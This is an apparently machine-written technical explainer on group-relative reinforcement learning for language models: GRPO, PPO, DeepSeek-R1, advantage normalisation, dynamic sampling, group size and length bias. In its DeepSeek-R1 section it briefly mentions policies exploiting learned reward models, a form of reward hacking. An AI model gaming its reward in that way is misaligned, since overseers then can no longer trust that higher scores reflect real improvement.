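# Reinforcement learning for language models with group-relative objectives: single-turn and multi-turn training, specialised domains and known failures

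## Background: training a language model by trial and reward

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program or a second model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 to improve a small mathematics model, and it spread after the company released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Developers still build on it in late 2026, sometimes in runs that take more machine time than the model's pre-training.

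### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pre-training sets those probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The American company Reflection pre-trained Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). After pre-training, a model has learned a great deal and can continue text fluently, but it does not consistently answer questions. Microsoft AI (2026), writing about its own model MAI-Thinking-1, adds that early training does not determine how a model should approach a long task or how much computation it should use for an answer.

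Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes part of the gap. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pre-training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods by the number that multiplies each token's contribution to the weight update. In SFT that number is 1 for every token of every example, so the model imitates whatever the examples contain, and the procedure never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, an intermediate method, the model writes its own answers and is trained only on the correct ones, so the multiplier is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the multiplier depends on a score and can be negative.

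In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. A rollout is one complete output that the policy produces during training. When the model works through several steps with tools or a user, the rollout is the whole interaction, which researchers also call a trajectory. The reward is a rollout's numerical score. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides an RL system into a generator that produces rollouts, an environment that returns a reward, and a trainer that updates the model's weights. The dataset supplies only prompts, so the system has to produce the rest of the training signal.

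In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used first for chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known solution or runs code written by the language model against tests. A verifier uses fewer resources than a reward model and is harder to exploit, but it requires tasks where a program can check whether the answer is correct.

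### The policy gradient and its baseline

Let x be a prompt, y a rollout, π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to y, and r(x, y) the reward. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average reward:

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible rollouts y.

The trainer needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The reward may come from a test suite, which has no derivative with respect to the weights. It does not need one. Only π depends on the weights, so ∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) · r(x, y). The chain rule gives ∇log π = ∇π / π, or ∇π = π · ∇log π, and therefore

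∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ].

The last expression is an average over rollouts sampled from the policy, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling some. A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the reward multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, Nathan Lambert describes one factor in this product as the direction of change that makes the output more likely and the other as how good the output was.

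The gradient estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. For example, consider a policy with one adjustable weight and two possible answers, each with probability one half. In the standard logistic form, ∇log π is +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. If the right answer earns a reward of 11 and the wrong one 10, multiplying by the reward gives an estimate of either +5.5 or −5 from a single sample. The average is 0.25, which is the true gradient, but on average half of the updates are large steps in the wrong direction.

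Subtracting a baseline b from the reward removes this noise. Any b will do, provided it does not depend on which answer the policy happened to sample, because its contribution averages to zero:

E[ b · ∇log π ] = b · Σ π · ∇log π = b · Σ ∇π = b · ∇(Σ π) = b · ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a constant baseline b from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. With b = 10.5 in the example, the right answer contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the wrong one (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Every sample now gives the true gradient, so the variance falls from about 27.6 to zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

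Wang and colleagues call the expected reward the optimal baseline, which is slightly too strong. The baseline that minimises the variance is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared size of its gradient. It equals the plain average only when the rewards and these weights are unrelated. If the toy policy receives rewards of 1 and 0 and has an 80% chance of giving the right answer, subtracting the plain average raises the variance from 0.0064 to 0.0576. The plain average is still the usual choice because it is easy to estimate and removes any offset that all the rewards share.

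### PPO and the price of a value model

Before GRPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual three-step procedure in 2022: fine-tune the model on human demonstrations, fit a reward model to human comparisons of outputs, then use PPO to train the language model to score higher on that reward model.

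PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the rollout's final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. Each token therefore has its own baseline. A setting called λ controls how much the advantage relies on these predictions. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token. Lower values rely more on how the predictions change from one token to the next, which reduces noise but adds errors from the value model.

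Sampling is expensive, so PPO uses the same rollouts for several updates. After the first of them, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the text, and PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio: the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. If a token had probability 0.20 at sampling and has 0.25 now, its ratio ρ is 1.25. PPO multiplies the advantage A by this ratio and limits the result through clipping:

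min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

With ε = 0.2 and A = +1, the token's probability ratio of 1.25 is above the upper limit of 1.2. The expression is constant there, so its gradient is zero and this rollout no longer raises the token's probability. With A = −1, the minimum is the unclipped value, −1.25, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability. Clipping therefore stops an update from moving a probability further in a direction it has already moved too far, but still allows the update to move it back.

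Clipping limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, while the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keeps it close to a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before RL. In the usual RLHF version, PPO subtracts β · log(π / π_ref) from the reward at each token, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If a token has probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model, its reward falls by 1.61β. The penalty discourages text that the reward model scores highly but the reference model would almost never generate.

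PPO in this form keeps four models in memory: the policy and value models, which are being trained, and the reference and reward models, which are frozen. In a common setup (16-bit weights and the Adam optimiser), a model being trained takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records, while a frozen model takes 2. If all four have 7 billion parameters, the policy and value models need about 112 gigabytes each, and the reference and reward models 14 each. The total is 252 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results, and the value model accounts for about 44% of it. The value model is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, while the value model has to predict it from every earlier one.

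### DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which removes PPO's value model. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each rollout's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, but moves the KL penalty out of the reward into a separate term. GRPO requires more sampling because the model must generate many rollouts for each question.

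In the first experiment, DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on mathematics and trained it on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model wrote 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each question. A learned reward model scored the answers, so this was not yet RLVR. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the RL data, which suggests that the gain was not limited to the kinds of question used in training.

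*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method famous. Its first model, R1-Zero, was trained with GRPO directly from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. Simple rules set the reward, with one part for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and another for placing the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model took the most common of 16 answers. Later models have far surpassed these scores, but at the time it was surprising that such a simple reward could produce long, self-correcting reasoning without human examples of it.

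R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek first ran SFT on a few thousand readable examples, then RL, a second round of SFT, and a final round of RL that added reward models for general requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this pipeline as the de facto reference implementation for RL-based reasoning, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success.

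GRPO's popularity is weak evidence that it learns better than PPO, and DeepSeek's own comparison suggests a narrower benefit. On MATH, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to GRPO at λ = 1. At λ = 1, PPO's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction, so the two methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. The comparison covers only one model and one task, but it is consistent with *DeepSeek-R1*, which argues for GRPO because it needs less memory and computation and is easier to tune. The paper also argues that value models are poorly suited to long reasoning, because the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer when the model goes back and revises its work.

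### The growth of reinforcement learning compute

R1's RL used much less compute than its pre-training. DeepSeek ran 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours on R1-Zero and for about 80 more on R1, about 142,000 GPU-hours in all. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compared this with two recent models.

| Model | Pre-training, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pre-training |
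|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

The Inkling row is the weakest, because its developer, Thinking Machines, published the length of the pre-training run but not the number of chips. Beam's row is better supported, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives both. Pre-training took under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and RL took four weeks on 10,500 of them. Four weeks are 672 hours, so pre-training used at most 4.13 million GPU-hours and RL used 7.06 million, at least 1.71 times as many. This calculation leaves out mid-training, a separate stage between the two. Lambert also cautions that RL spends much of its time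 sampling, so its share of the computation is smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

Estimates for whole companies show the same shift. In a SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduces, pre-training falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training, including RL, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

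Much of the extra machine time goes into rollouts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million rollouts, while Beam's run produced more than 100 million. In many of Beam's rollouts, the model edited a code repository or typed commands into a terminal, which requires a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments. The learning rule has changed much less than the scale, and Reflection describes Beam's as a "GRPO-style policy-gradient method".

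## From a group of scored answers to a training signal

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, an ordinary baseline that few researchers object to. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This second step is more contentious because it changes what training maximises, and several of GRPO's successors drop or replace it.

### The advantage of one rollout

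Suppose the policy writes G rollouts for one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G. Rollout i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets this same number. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trace this to the reward arriving only at the end: GRPO can tell which rollouts were good, but not which of their tokens made them good.

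For example, a verifier scores a group of G = 8 answers, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are right, μ = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Without dividing by σ, the advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25. The eight advantages sum to zero in both cases.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, their advantages depend only on how many in the group are right. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) shows that if k of the G answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one has −√(k/(G − k)). Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 therefore doesn't change the advantages. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. For example, in a group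 of eight, a single right answer gets +2.65, and a single wrong answer gets −2.65.

### Why the group mean is a valid baseline

A baseline should be independent of the sampled answer. The group mean μ is not quite independent, because it includes that answer's reward, r_i. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a close relative of GRPO, avoids this by comparing each r_i with b_i, the average of the other G − 1 rewards.

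The two baselines turn out to be almost the same. The group's total reward is r_i + (G − 1)b_i, so μ = [r_i + (G − 1)b_i] / G, and therefore

r_i − μ = ((G − 1)/G) · (r_i − b_i).

In the example, one of the seven other answers is also right when the answer being scored is right, so its leave-one-out advantage is 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.857. Multiplying this by 7/8 gives the mean-centred advantage, 0.75. A wrong answer has a leave-one-out advantage of −2/7, which the same factor turns into −0.25. Compared with leave-one-out, subtracting the group mean shrinks every advantage by the same factor, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. The average update still points in the direction of the true gradient.

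### What the division by the standard deviation does

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what a single group contributes to the update when rewards are right or wrong. Let s_i be the gradient of rollout i's log-probability, the direction that makes the rollout more likely. Let s̄₊ be the average of these directions over the k right answers and s̄₋ the average over the G − k wrong ones. Before any clipping or KL penalty, the group contributes

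g = (1/G) Σ A_i · s_i.

Each right answer has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ = (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong one has −k/(Gσ). Collecting the right and wrong answers gives

g = [k(G − k) / (G²σ)] · (s̄₊ − s̄₋).

Since σ² = k(G − k)/G², the fraction equals σ²/σ, and

g = σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋).

The update moves the policy towards the average right answer and away from the average wrong one, and its size is multiplied by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the trainer doesn't divide by σ when computing advantages, the multiplier is σ² instead.

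| Right answers out of 8 | Multiplier with the division (σ) | Multiplier without it (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update. This is strictly true only in their simplest model, where each prompt has one adjustable weight and s̄₊ − s̄₋ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of s̄₊ − s̄₋ varies from prompt to prompt. The formula also holds only for the first update after sampling, while the importance ratio is still 1.

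The table shows that a lopsided group loses less of its influence when GRPO divides by σ. This division also changes the training objective. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt, and suppose the group is very large, so that μ is close to p and σ is close to √(p(1 − p)). Mean-centred rewards produce ∇p, the gradient of the success rate, and dividing by σ turns this into ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). Since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this result formally. It also shows that subtracting a KL penalty from the reward before the division would distort this objective, so the penalty has to be applied afterwards.

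The arcsine objective and the plain success rate are both highest when the policy solves every prompt, but the arcsine objective gives more weight to gains on very hard and very easy prompts. The weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on a prompt. It is 2.0 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%, so a small gain at either extreme counts for more than twice as much as the same gain at 50%.

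Even with the division, extreme prompts do not dominate the training. In the one-weight model, the division raises the update from a prompt at 5% success from 19% to about 44% of the size of the update from one at 50%. Bay and Yearick estimate the overall effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the share of 64 attempts that Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B got right on each. For very large groups, the division raises the share of the total update that goes to prompts below 10% or above 90% success from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because the answers in a small group on such a prompt often all get the same score.

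### Dropping the division, or moving it to the batch

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known objection to dividing by the standard deviation. The paper calls the extra weight on very easy or very hard prompts a "question-level difficulty bias" and removes it by using r_i − μ alone. Its method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), also removes GRPO's division by answer length. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. The result shows that training can work without either division, but it is weak evidence about the standard deviation alone, because the recipe also drops the length division and changes the choice of training questions and the prompt format.

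The extra weight is a bias if the goal is the highest average success rate, but it may be useful if the goal is to improve on problems the policy almost always fails. Bay and Yearick have some evidence that it helps with such problems. They simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter and a starting difficulty taken from Big-Math, and trained for 150 steps with groups of eight. On the quarter of prompts that began as the hardest, GRPO reached an average success rate of 0.99 and Dr. GRPO reached 0.88.

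The simulation differs greatly from a language model, where training on one problem changes the answers to others. Step size can also explain part of the gap. Because σ is never above 0.5, σ² is at most half of σ, so Dr. GRPO takes smaller steps at every difficulty unless its learning rate is raised. The optimisers used for language models largely cancel such overall differences in scale, so the simulation may overstate the advantage of dividing by σ.

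A third option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two versions. The basic one needs only one answer per prompt. It subtracts a KL penalty from the rewards and standardises the results across the batch. The version for reasoning tasks subtracts the group mean, as GRPO does, and then divides by the batch's standard deviation. Since every prompt in the batch has the same divisor, the division no longer gives extra weight to extreme prompts. This second version amounts to Dr. GRPO's advantage with a self-adjusting step size.

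Hu and colleagues object to dividing by the group's own standard deviation, σ, on several grounds. One is that σ depends on the same few rewards as the numerator, which biases the estimate. Another is that the advantage explodes when the rewards in a group are nearly equal and σ approaches zero. The advantage is in fact bounded, since no member of a group of eight can lie more than √7 ≈ 2.65 standard deviations from the mean, but tiny differences in reward can still produce large advantages. If a reward model scores seven answers at 0.70 and one at 0.71, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer among seven wrong ones. A right-or-wrong verifier cannot produce such near-ties, so this objection matters mainly for graded rewards.

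Hu and colleagues' experiments favour the batch-wide version. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained to solve mathematics problems with Python, averaged 24.1% across several competitions with the batch-wide method, against 22.6% with GRPO and 21.9% with PPO. The batch-wide method also used a different KL penalty in this experiment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divisor. In another experiment, they trained on only 30 AIME questions from 2024 and tested on those from 2025. GRPO scored 95.0% on the training questions but solved only 0.4% of the new ones, given 16 attempts at each. The basic version of REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% on the training questions and 40.0% on the new ones. Serious runs use far more than 30 questions, and larger tests show a smaller difference. Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a separate study with experiments of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, which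 found batch-level normalisation only "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance".

### Silent groups and dynamic sampling

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every r_i − μ is zero. The group is silent, and no choice of divisor can help. For a prompt with success rate p, the probability of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

When each answer has a probability p = 0.5 of being correct and the group size is G = 8, the chance that the answers are all correct or all wrong is under 1%. At p = 0.05, it is about 0.95⁸, or 66%, so roughly two out of three groups on such a prompt use eight rollouts and yield no training signal.

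Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would give no training signal. Drawing groups directly from the 64 recorded attempts, instead of using the formula, gives 43%. The share falls slowly as groups get larger, to 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. Llama solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, and the calculation assumes that these problems give no signal at any group size. Some of them probably would with enough attempts, since a problem with a 1% success rate has about an even chance of producing no right answer in 64 attempts.

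Groups whose answers all receive the same score can also do harm, because the reward contributes nothing and only the KL penalty changes the policy. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that this happened because shorter answers accumulate less KL penalty. In a large dataset, other prompts would normally hide this effect.

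*DAPO* (2025), a GRPO variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced the usual remedy, dynamic sampling. The method samples more prompts than it needs, discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full of mixed groups. The share of prompts the policy always solves keeps rising during training, so without replacements, fewer and fewer prompts would contribute to each update and the updates would become noisier.

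In DAPO's main experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16 answers per prompt, dynamic sampling raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of DAPO's five changes to plain GRPO, which scored 30%. DAPO added the changes one after another, so the effect of dynamic sampling without the other four is unknown. The extra sampling need not slow training much, because the time a batch takes usually depends on its longest answers. The run with dynamic sampling also reached the same accuracy sooner than the run without it.

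Other comparisons are less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that at G = 8 dynamic sampling raised the quantity that training optimises but not the accuracy, and required considerably more computation. It suggests that the filter may remove all the right answers to a prompt and keep the inferior ones. DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups, so either this explanation is mistaken or the experiment tested a different filter. Two papers that use the complete DAPO recipe as a baseline give a better reason for caution. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 46.8% for DAPO and 46.5% for GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAPO was about a point behind GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model.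 The eight-point gain evidently does not carry over to every model and setting.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that because DAPO uses the same group size for every prompt, it discards most groups from hard prompts and pushes training towards problems of middling difficulty. The first claim is correct, but plain GRPO already has the second effect. A group whose answers all score the same contributes zero to the update whether or not the trainer keeps it, so removing it takes nothing away from the hard prompts. Dynamic sampling makes each batch less wasteful, but it does not find the missing right answers. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of rollouts by prompt, so that a hard prompt gets more chances to produce a right answer, and the two methods can be combined. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but enlarges the advantage of the rare right answers that hard prompts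 do produce.

### Is the group advantage biased?

Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO's advantage estimates are systematically biased for hard and easy prompts. Their main theorem assumes independent right-or-wrong rewards and compares the mean-centred advantage, r_i − μ, with the ideal advantage, r_i − p, where μ is the group's mean reward and p is the policy's true success rate. In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, the mean-centred advantage is too low on average when p is below one half, too high when p is above one half, and unbiased when p is exactly one half.

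A mixed group contains at least one right answer, so with G = 8 its mean is at least 1/8. If the true success rate is 5%, every mixed group makes the prompt look easier than it is. The means of these groups average about 0.15, so the baseline is about three times too high. Dividing by σ does not remove the error, since σ comes from the same selected groups. The same problem can arise with graded rewards if the trainer updates only on groups whose scores differ by enough.

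This is consistent with the leave-one-out result, in which the only bias is a constant factor, because that result averages over all groups, including those whose answers all get the same score. Consider a wrong answer to the prompt with 5% success, whose ideal advantage is −0.05. In about 30% of cases, at least one of the other seven answers is right, and the wrong answer's average advantage is then −0.145, almost three times the ideal size. In the remaining 70%, all eight answers are wrong and the advantage is zero. The overall average is 0.30 × (−0.145) ≈ −0.044, which is 7/8 of −0.05, as the leave-one-out result predicts.

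For a right answer to the same prompt, the ideal advantage is 0.95 and the average in mixed groups is 0.83. The average is again 7/8 of the ideal, a factor that applies to all prompts alike, although Yang and colleagues count this as underestimating right answers to hard prompts. Counting only mixed groups hardly affects the average, because when the model gets a prompt right 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts that contains a right answer almost certainly contains a wrong one too.

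The error therefore does less damage than the paper's title suggests. Silent groups, whose answers all receive the same score, add nothing to the gradient, so the average update over mixed groups points in the same direction as the average over all groups. For this prompt it is about three times as large, but mixed groups are correspondingly rarer. With mean-centred advantages, hard prompts receive the same share of the update as they would if training directly maximised the plain success rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group baseline is unbiased when silent groups are included.

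The proposed correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), is better understood as a deliberate preference for hard prompts. It keeps a running estimate C of the policy's success rate across recent batches and compares each group's mean μ with it. If μ is below C, the method multiplies the advantages of right answers by e^|μ − C| and those of wrong answers by e^−|μ − C|, ignoring a constant. If μ is above C, it does the reverse. In the example with two right answers out of eight, a running estimate of 0.5 would change the advantage of each right answer from +1.73 to +2.22 and that of each wrong answer from −0.58 to −0.45.

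Adding the reweighting to GRPO seems to help. It raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 49.6% to 52.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 25.7% to 27.1% with a small Llama model. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain on MATH problems came almost entirely from the hardest levels. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave between 47.8% and 48.1%, so most of the improvement comes from favouring hard prompts rather than from the running estimate. This fits the simulated result for GRPO's own division and weakens the case for treating every departure from the plain success rate as an error.

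### How large a group should be

Larger groups are less often silent, and they estimate the mean and standard deviation more accurately. Bay and Yearick turn the second benefit into a rule. With a finite group, the expected value of σ is lower than √(p(1 − p)), and GRPO's average update falls short of its large-group value by a fraction of roughly 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). To keep the shortfall below ε, the group needs about

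G ≥ 1 / (8ε · p(1 − p)).

For a shortfall of 5%, the rule gives 10 rollouts when the success rate is 50% and 53 when it is 5%. The exact requirements are somewhat higher because the approximation does not fully account for silent groups.

| Success rate | Silent groups at G = 8 | Silent groups at G = 16 | Group size for 95% of the large-group update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 11 |
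| 30% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 14 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 36 |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 69 |

The rule applies when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO. If they are only mean-centred, the update reaches (G − 1)/G of its full size at every difficulty, so a group of 20 is enough for 95% on any prompt. The rule also doesn't determine how to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prompts. On Big-Math, 1,000 rollouts make 125 groups of eight, of which about 70 contain both correct and incorrect answers, or 15 to 16 groups of 64, of which about 13 do. The larger groups give a steadier signal for each prompt and can provide one on harder prompts, but they cover far fewer prompts.

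Chang and colleagues found that GRPO and DAPO gained less and less as the group size increased from 2 to 256 with the total number of rollouts held fixed. They attribute this to overlap between the rollouts' gradients. Because the advantages sum to zero, anything that all the gradients have in common cancels out of the update. Suppose two rollouts have the gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the advantages +1 and −1. Their average contribution is (0, 0.1), which keeps only the small difference between them. More rollouts therefore strengthen the update only if their gradients differ in new ways.

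Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K. The gradients of a group were concentrated in about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight members. A group of two can't have more than two directions, so the group of eight is the most informative case. The model still learned faster with larger groups. We would expect this for right-or-wrong rewards, because each group supplies a single direction, s̄₊ − s̄₋, and extra rollouts make the estimate of that direction more accurate.

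Chang and colleagues treat the cancellation as lost learning and try to recover some of it. Their method, SALT, finds the directions in which the batch's gradients are most concentrated and keeps the part of the advantages that lies along them. It then adds back part of the remainder, from positive advantages only, and adds more when cancellation is severe. Trained with groups of eight, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained 2.4 points on average across five benchmarks, and training took 7.7% longer. In the group-size experiment, SALT kept improving as groups grew.

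The evidence for SALT's explanation is weaker than the evidence for its gains. A baseline is meant to remove the part of the gradient that all rollouts share, since that part carries no information about which answers were better, so strong cancellation can be a sign that the baseline is working. With a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups also mean fewer prompts or fewer updates, which could produce diminishing returns without any overlap. Chang and colleagues do test the geometry directly, however. When they kept SALT's new advantages but assigned them to the wrong rollouts, the measured benefit to the update mostly disappeared. They also state that SALT no longer follows an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, so the case for it depends on benchmark results.

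## The update rule: clipping, answer length and distance from the starting model

The sign of an advantage determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely. The rest of the GRPO objective determines how much of that push each token receives, when the push stops, and how far the policy can drift from the model it started as. For one prompt, GRPO maximises

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_it · A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · D_it ].

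Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, ρ_it is the importance ratio of its token t, and the min and clip work as in PPO. D_it estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model at that token, and β controls how strongly the objective penalises that movement.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book for practitioners, describes every named variant as "GRPO, with one or two axes swapped". Two variants change the clipping. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, introduced Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO). *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), by Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, proposed the method of the same name (GSPO).

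| Part of the objective | GRPO | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Subtracts the group mean, divides by the group's standard deviation | Dr. GRPO drops the division; REINFORCE++ divides by the batch's standard deviation |
| Averaging over tokens | Every answer in the group counts equally | DAPO: every token in the group counts equally; Dr. GRPO: fixed divisor |
| Clipping bounds | Equally far above and below 1 | DAPO: higher upper bound |
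| Effect of clipping | Removes the token's gradient | CISPO: caps the token's weight and keeps its gradient |
| Importance ratio | One per token | GSPO: one per answer |
| KL penalty | Included | DAPO, Dr. GRPO and CISPO: none |

### Answer length

GRPO gives every answer the same total weight and divides it among the answer's tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, while shorter right answers are reinforced more per token. Liu and colleagues call this a length bias, and *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same mechanism.

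DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. For a group of two answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, the weights before multiplying by the advantage are as follows.

| Averaging | Each token of the short answer | Each token of the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| Per token (DAPO) | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
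| Fixed length of 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give every token in a group the same weight, but DAPO's weight varies between groups with the total length of the answers. If both answers were ten times as long, DAPO would give each token a tenth of the weight, while Dr. GRPO's weights would stay the same. Only Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor preserves the policy gradient, which multiplies the advantage by the sum of the tokens' gradients, not their average. Both methods let long answers dominate the update, and in this group the long answer supplies ten elevenths of the total weight.

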